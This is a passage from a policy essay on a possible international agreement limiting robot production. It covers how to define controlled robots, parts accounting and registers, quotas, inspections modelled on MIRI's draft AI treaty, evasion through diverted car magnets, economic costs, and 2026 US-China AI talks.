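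This definition suits an agency worried about spying and hijacking, but it would be a poor basis for a production limit. It covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers, as National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* points out, but leaves out fixed industrial arms, which robot factories use to build other robots. A manufacturer could also escape it by selling a humanoid without a network connection and letting the buyer add one.

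A limit on parts would work better if robots were defined by their joints. A controlled robot could be any programmable machine with at least four powered joints above a minimum torque. This would cover humanoids, four-legged robots and most industrial arms, but not robot vacuums or most warehouse platforms. The torque threshold would keep fingers, whose number varies widely between designs, out of the joint count.

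Some machine tools have five powered axes, so the agreement would have to exempt them, along with the surgical robots and powered wheelchairs that the American definition already exempts. Manufacturers might also evade the limit by selling robots as modules with three joints each. MIRI's draft addresses similar evasion by counting together all chips that share a site or a fast network, and a robot agreement could count together the joints of modules designed to connect.

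Vague definitions already make robots hard to count. Unitree reports shipping over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while Omdia estimates about 4,200. The Body Problem attributes the difference to disagreement about what a humanoid is.

### Which part to count, and who reports it

Actuators are the natural unit for a limit, because every controlled robot needs several, whatever gears and magnets they contain. But some robot makers build their own actuators and could hide part of their output, so inspectors would need to compare the number of robots a company declares with its purchases of magnets, reducers and motors.

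For any one part, the comparison is simple bookkeeping. If a company acquires $P$ parts in a year and declares $R$ robots with $a$ parts each, the number it can't explain is

$$U = P - aR - \Delta S - W,$$

where $\Delta S$ is the growth in its stock and $W$ is the number it scrapped or sold as spares. Suppose a company buys 300,000 reducers and declares 10,000 humanoids with 25 reducers each. Its stock has grown by 15,000, and it has used 5,000 as spares. The remaining 30,000 reducers are enough for 1,200 undeclared humanoids.

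Both the seller and the buyer of each part should report the sale, so that a company can't balance its accounts by falsifying only its own records. Companies currently disclose very little. The Body Problem examined the annual reports of six American companies that make robots or automation equipment. All acknowledged depending on single suppliers for some parts, but none named the suppliers.

China and the United States already collect some of the information that a register would need, though neither shares it with the other. China's licence applications require foreign buyers to explain how they will use magnets. Fenwick's *FCC bans new foreign produced advanced robotic devices and power inverters* reports that companies seeking an exemption from the American rule must give the Department of War details of their investors, suppliers and manufacturing. The requirement also covers American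 companies whose robots contain too many foreign parts.

MIRI's draft would give states 120 days to register their large chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and require an update at least every 90 days. The same timetable seems feasible for reducer plants and large robot factories. Updates may need to be more frequent, because humanoid output that doubles every six months grows by about 40 percent in 90 days.

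### Setting the limit and answering a breach

MIRI's draft cites two arms-control treaties that show different ways to set a limit. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers. In 1991 they agreed to cap deployed warheads at 6,000 each.

A freeze on humanoid production would favour China. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) forecasts that China will produce nearly 70 percent of the world's humanoids in 2026, while Smart Analytics Global attributes 97 percent of shipments in the first half of the year to Chinese makers. If a ceiling of 100,000 humanoids a year were divided in proportion to current output, all the countries outside China would together get between 3,000 and 30,000. Equal ceilings of 50,000 for China and the United States would instead favour the United States, because American production could grow many times over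 while Chinese production would have to stop growing almost immediately.

Limiting growth might be easier to negotiate. If every country were allowed to increase production by 25 percent a year, output would rise from the 50,000 humanoids projected for 2026 to about 122,000 in 2030, compared with Smart Analytics Global's forecast of half a million. Countries that make very few robots would want a minimum allowance, which would raise the total somewhat.

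The agreement would also need separate ceilings for humanoids and industrial arms. A single ceiling on joints would let a country stop making arms and use the joints for humanoids instead. The limits would have to change as designers learned to build robots with fewer parts. MIRI's draft lets the head of the agency change a threshold in urgent cases, and the change can stand for 30 days before it needs a council's approval.

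Under MIRI's draft, a state accused of cheating by another state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then order an inspection by majority vote, and the accused state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. These rules would suit robots well, since a factory can't easily hide 100,000 humanoids in a day.

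The draft's penalties range from extra monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. MIRI defends such strikes because it believes a single superintelligence could kill everyone. A country that exceeds its robot quota creates no comparable emergency, so other countries would usually have time for milder measures, such as withholding parts, which works only while the violator can't make them itself.

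### Four instruments

Governments could apply a limit in four ways, and most agreements would probably combine some of them.

| Instrument | What it limits | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export denial | Foreign robot makers | Customs checks | The supplying country keeps building robots |
| End-use licensing | Individual buyers | Officials who review and check each buyer | Buyers resell parts; officials delay licences for political reasons |
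| Production quotas | Total output of a part | Inspectors at parts plants | Other industries lose supply; robot makers redesign |
| Register of parts and robots | Nothing by itself | Reports from parts makers and robot makers | False reports and undeclared plants |

Export denial is the easiest measure to start because a government can do it alone. An agreement would still need it for countries that refuse to join. Under MIRI's draft, members would similarly be expected to refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members.

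An agreement should control magnets through end-use licensing that also covers the supplier country's own robot makers. Production quotas are a better fit for precision reducers, because robots probably account for a much larger share of the demand for reducers than for magnets. The register is worth starting first, even without a limit. It would show how many robots each country makes and how reliable the reports are, and states that joined would give up little except some commercial secrecy.

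### Which countries would have to join

The necessary members depend on the part.

| Part | Countries that would have to join | Who would suffer most from a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | China and Japan; soon also the United States, Estonia and Malaysia | Robot makers outside China |
| Precision reducers | Japan and China; Germany and the United States, where Harmonic Drive also has plants | Chinese makers of industrial arms |
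| Roller screws | Japan, several European countries, China | Chinese makers of humanoids for heavy work |
| Gear-grinding machines | Japan, Germany, Switzerland, United States | Chinese gear makers that want to expand |
| Main processors | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, China | Chinese makers of robots that run large models on board |

An agreement on robot parts would need more than two countries. MIRI's draft gives permanent council seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. That would be a strange arrangement for robot parts, because Japan and Germany, which make many of the best gears and machine tools, would have to compete for elected seats.

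China has the strongest position overall. The United States could withhold processors, but that would do little to reduce the number of robots, so it would probably also have to offer China something, such as access to data-centre chips or lower tariffs.

### Could mutual dependence hold an agreement together?

The dispute over chips and rare earths gives some reason for hope. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. Eight days later, China still extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China also needed to hold off on reimposing its rare-earth controls. Reimposing them would wreck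 the trade truce, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Both governments have so far been afraid to take some of the most damaging steps available to them. An agreement could use that fear by making the continued supply of parts depend on keeping to the limit. China would sell magnets only to countries that stayed within their quotas, and Japan and Europe would sell gears on the same condition.

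Suppose a country secretly makes twice its quota for six months before inspectors find out, and gains six months' worth of permitted production. Other members then stop selling it reducers. If it needs 18 months to replace them and has six months of stock, it loses 12 months of production, so cheating was a mistake. With 12 months of stock, it breaks even. In general, cheating pays if

$$E > T - C,$$

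where $E$ is the extra production, $T$ the replacement time and $C$ the remaining stock, all in months. An agreement would therefore have to limit stocks of parts as well as robot production. The punishment would also be weaker if the violator could switch to quasi-direct drive within a year.

This calculation gives every country a reason to end its own dependence before signing. A country that makes all its own parts can leave the agreement without losing its supply, while its partners can still be cut off. China's efforts to replace foreign gears began long before anyone proposed a limit, and American policy now shows the same motive. Under the FCC rule, a robot counts as American only if it is made in the United States and more than 65 percent of its component cost is domestic, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029.

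The rule affects actuators in particular. The Body Problem cites Hyundai Mobis as saying that they account for over 60 percent of a humanoid's material cost. Even if everything else in the robot were American, at least 40 percent of the actuators, by value, would have to be American too. In 2029 the figure rises to almost 60 percent. If American companies can supply these actuators, China will have less power to punish the United States for breaking an agreement.

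An agreement could require inspections of new parts plants from the day they open. It could hardly forbid countries from building them, because no large government would promise to remain vulnerable to a rival. Withholding parts might support an agreement in its first few years, but it would later have to rely more on inspections.

### If one percent of car magnets leaked

Parts for a few robots are easy to move. Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that employees of American robot startups have flown parts home from China in their luggage to keep prototypes going. Large-scale evasion would more likely go through another industry that buys the same part.

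By Alden's estimate, the electric cars sold in 2025 contained 30.1 million kilograms of NdFeB magnets. One percent of that is 301,000 kilograms. At 2 to 4.5 kilograms per humanoid, it would be enough for

$$\frac{301{,}000}{4.5} \approx 67{,}000 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{301{,}000}{2} \approx 150{,}000$$

humanoids, or roughly four to twelve times the number shipped in 2025. Car magnets withstand more heat than most robot joints require, so their grade wouldn't be a problem. Someone would have to cut them into smaller pieces, though. If a third of the material were lost in cutting, the remainder would still supply 45,000 to 100,000 humanoids.

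Inspectors would have trouble noticing the diversion. The average car motor in Alden's estimate contains 1.56 kilograms of magnet, so carmakers could hide the diversion by overstating the amount in each motor by 16 grams. They could also report slightly more scrap than they produced.

Accounting for reducers as well as magnets would cut the number of robots an evader could build, but only by a little more than half. The figure of 150,000 assumes robots with high gear ratios, which need 20 to 30 reducers each, or 3 to 4.5 million in all. That is more than Harmonic Drive's Ariake plant can make in a year. If only one percent of the plant's annual capacity leaked, it would supply about 900 to 1,300 humanoids. But the evader could instead build robots with quasi-direct drives, which need no precision reducers. Each would use 4.5 kilograms of magnet, so the leaked magnets would still be enough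 for 67,000.

The number of robots an evader can build is therefore

$$N = \max_{d}\;\min_{p}\;\frac{L_p}{a_{dp}},$$

where $L_p$ is the leaked amount of part $p$ and $a_{dp}$ is the amount that design $d$ needs. For each design, the scarcest controlled part limits production, but the evader chooses the design that allows the most robots.

To close this gap, the agreement would need to track a part that every design requires. Motors are the obvious candidate. The industrial arms and humanoids expected in 2026 will together need 5 to 6 million joint motors. If one percent of those motors were diverted, they would be enough for about 1,700 to 3,000 humanoids.

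| Parts in the accounts | What the evader would build | Humanoids from a 1% leak of each part |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | Robots with high gear ratios | 150,000 |
| Magnets and strain-wave reducers | Almost only quasi-direct drives | About 67,000 |
| Magnets, reducers and joint motors | Any design | 1,700–3,000 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes inspectors know of every motor plant. An evader who could wind motors in secret would again be limited only by magnets and reducers. Using ferrite magnets everywhere except a humanoid's hands would also make evasion easier, because the one percent of NdFeB magnets diverted from cars could then supply 450,000 to a million robots. Accounts for several parts would probably catch a company that cheated on a large scale, but a government that controlled its own car and motor factories would have a good chance of evading them.

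### Chip rules that would and wouldn't work for robots

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Such centres may be hard to detect, and developers may learn to spread a training run over many of them, but they all need chips from a narrow supply chain. The same reasoning applies to robots, since workers can assemble humanoids in an ordinary warehouse.

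Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but that most methods of checking what chips are computing need years of research. An agreement that limited only the number of robots would avoid this problem, because inspectors can count gearboxes without knowing what software the robots run.

Other parts of MIRI's draft would be harder to copy.

| Provision for chips | Would it work for robot parts? |
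|---|---|
| Plants stop production if the agency can't monitor them | Yes for reducers and magnets; doubtful for motors, which too many plants can make |
| Members need case-by-case approval to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other | Partly; carmakers need the same gear-grinding machines |
| The agency gets 14 days' notice before chips move | Only for machine tools and bulk shipments |
| Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction | Yes; joints from scrapped robots could go into new ones |
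| All but small groups of chips stay in declared buildings | No; robots have to go where the work is |
| The agency restricts research into better chips | Hardly; the equivalent would restrict research into better motors |

MIRI would leave groups of chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s largely unmonitored, because it considers them too small to be dangerous. Robots have no such safe group size. A humanoid can do the same job whether its owner has one or a thousand, so a million small businesses with one robot each would add as much labour as a single company with a million. A limit would therefore have to apply when robots are made.

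Restrictions on research would be even less welcome. Better ferrite motors would help robot makers evade a limit on NdFeB magnets, but they would also make cars cheaper and reduce dependence on China. Governments are paying for such research and would be unlikely to ban it.

Countries willing to sign MIRI's treaty might need a robot limit less. If they stopped developing more capable AI, there would be no superintelligence to run the robots. A robot limit is more useful as insurance in case AI development continues or a ban on it fails.

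### What a limit would cost

The economic cost of a limit would be small at first, since few humanoids do productive work yet, but it could later become very large. Preventing the production of a million of Davidson and Hadshar's hypothetical humanoids, each doing $240,000 worth of labour a year, would cost $240 billion a year in lost work. As robots improved, both the case for a limit and the pressure to abandon it would grow stronger.

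Countries with ageing populations would lose some of the most valuable work robots could do. Nearly three in ten people in Japan are 65 or older, and robots that could lift patients or help them wash would relieve a shortage of carers. Japan would also be one of the countries that had to withhold parts. Negotiators could exempt care robots, but a general-purpose humanoid that can lift a patient can also carry boxes in a factory. Exempting only specialised machines would be safer but would exclude the robots that might eventually be most helpful.

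Armed forces would object too. The American government's security assessment calls advanced robotics critical to defence, homeland security and rebuilding industry, according to National Law Review. A country that kept to a limit while its rival cheated might have to risk soldiers on missions its rival could give to robots. Governments would probably demand an exemption for military robots and refuse to let foreign inspectors into the factories that made them. An exemption would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would leave uncontrolled the robots most useful in a coup, and a military humanoid could still do factory work.

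A badly designed limit would also hurt industries outside robotics. If governments cut magnet supply by 10 percent and every user lost the same share, carmakers would lose the magnets for about 1.9 million motors. At 2026 production levels, the same cut would prevent the production of only 5,000 humanoids. It would also hurt wind power, because a large turbine without a gearbox can contain several tonnes of magnets, enough for a thousand or more humanoids. Licensing magnets by use would avoid most of this damage, but magnets could still reach robot makers through car factories.

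These costs are a strong argument against a strict limit today, but a weaker one against a register, or against a ceiling well above current production that would restrict manufacturers only if output grew very fast.

### What Washington and Beijing are doing

The United States and China have begun to talk about the dangers of advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents and compare methods for testing AI models before release. His remarks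 in the report do not mention robots.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both men favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and wouldn't allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

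Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow. A limit on robots would be far more ambitious than anything the two governments have discussed in public.

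American policy on robots is moving away from restraint. In June 2026, the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, and the FCC's rule followed in July. TrendForce describes the rule as partly an effort to build up the American robot industry. The rule applies only to new models, according to an FCC fact sheet, and companies can still import robots for research. Founders of American startups told reporters that the 65 percent requirement is nearly impossible to meet now, but Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, welcomed the protection from cheaper Chinese competitors.

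The rule may slow American robot sales for a while. If it works as intended, it will eventually create a second large robot supply chain, with more plants for inspectors to watch. China is meanwhile subsidising its own robot industry and encouraging companies to share technology, and neither government has shown any interest in limiting robot production.

They may find it easier to agree about hijacking. The American security assessment describes how someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the new incident channel to focus on AI incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. An AI system that took over a large fleet of robots could easily cause both, and officials preparing for that would want to know how many robots each country has and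 who makes them.
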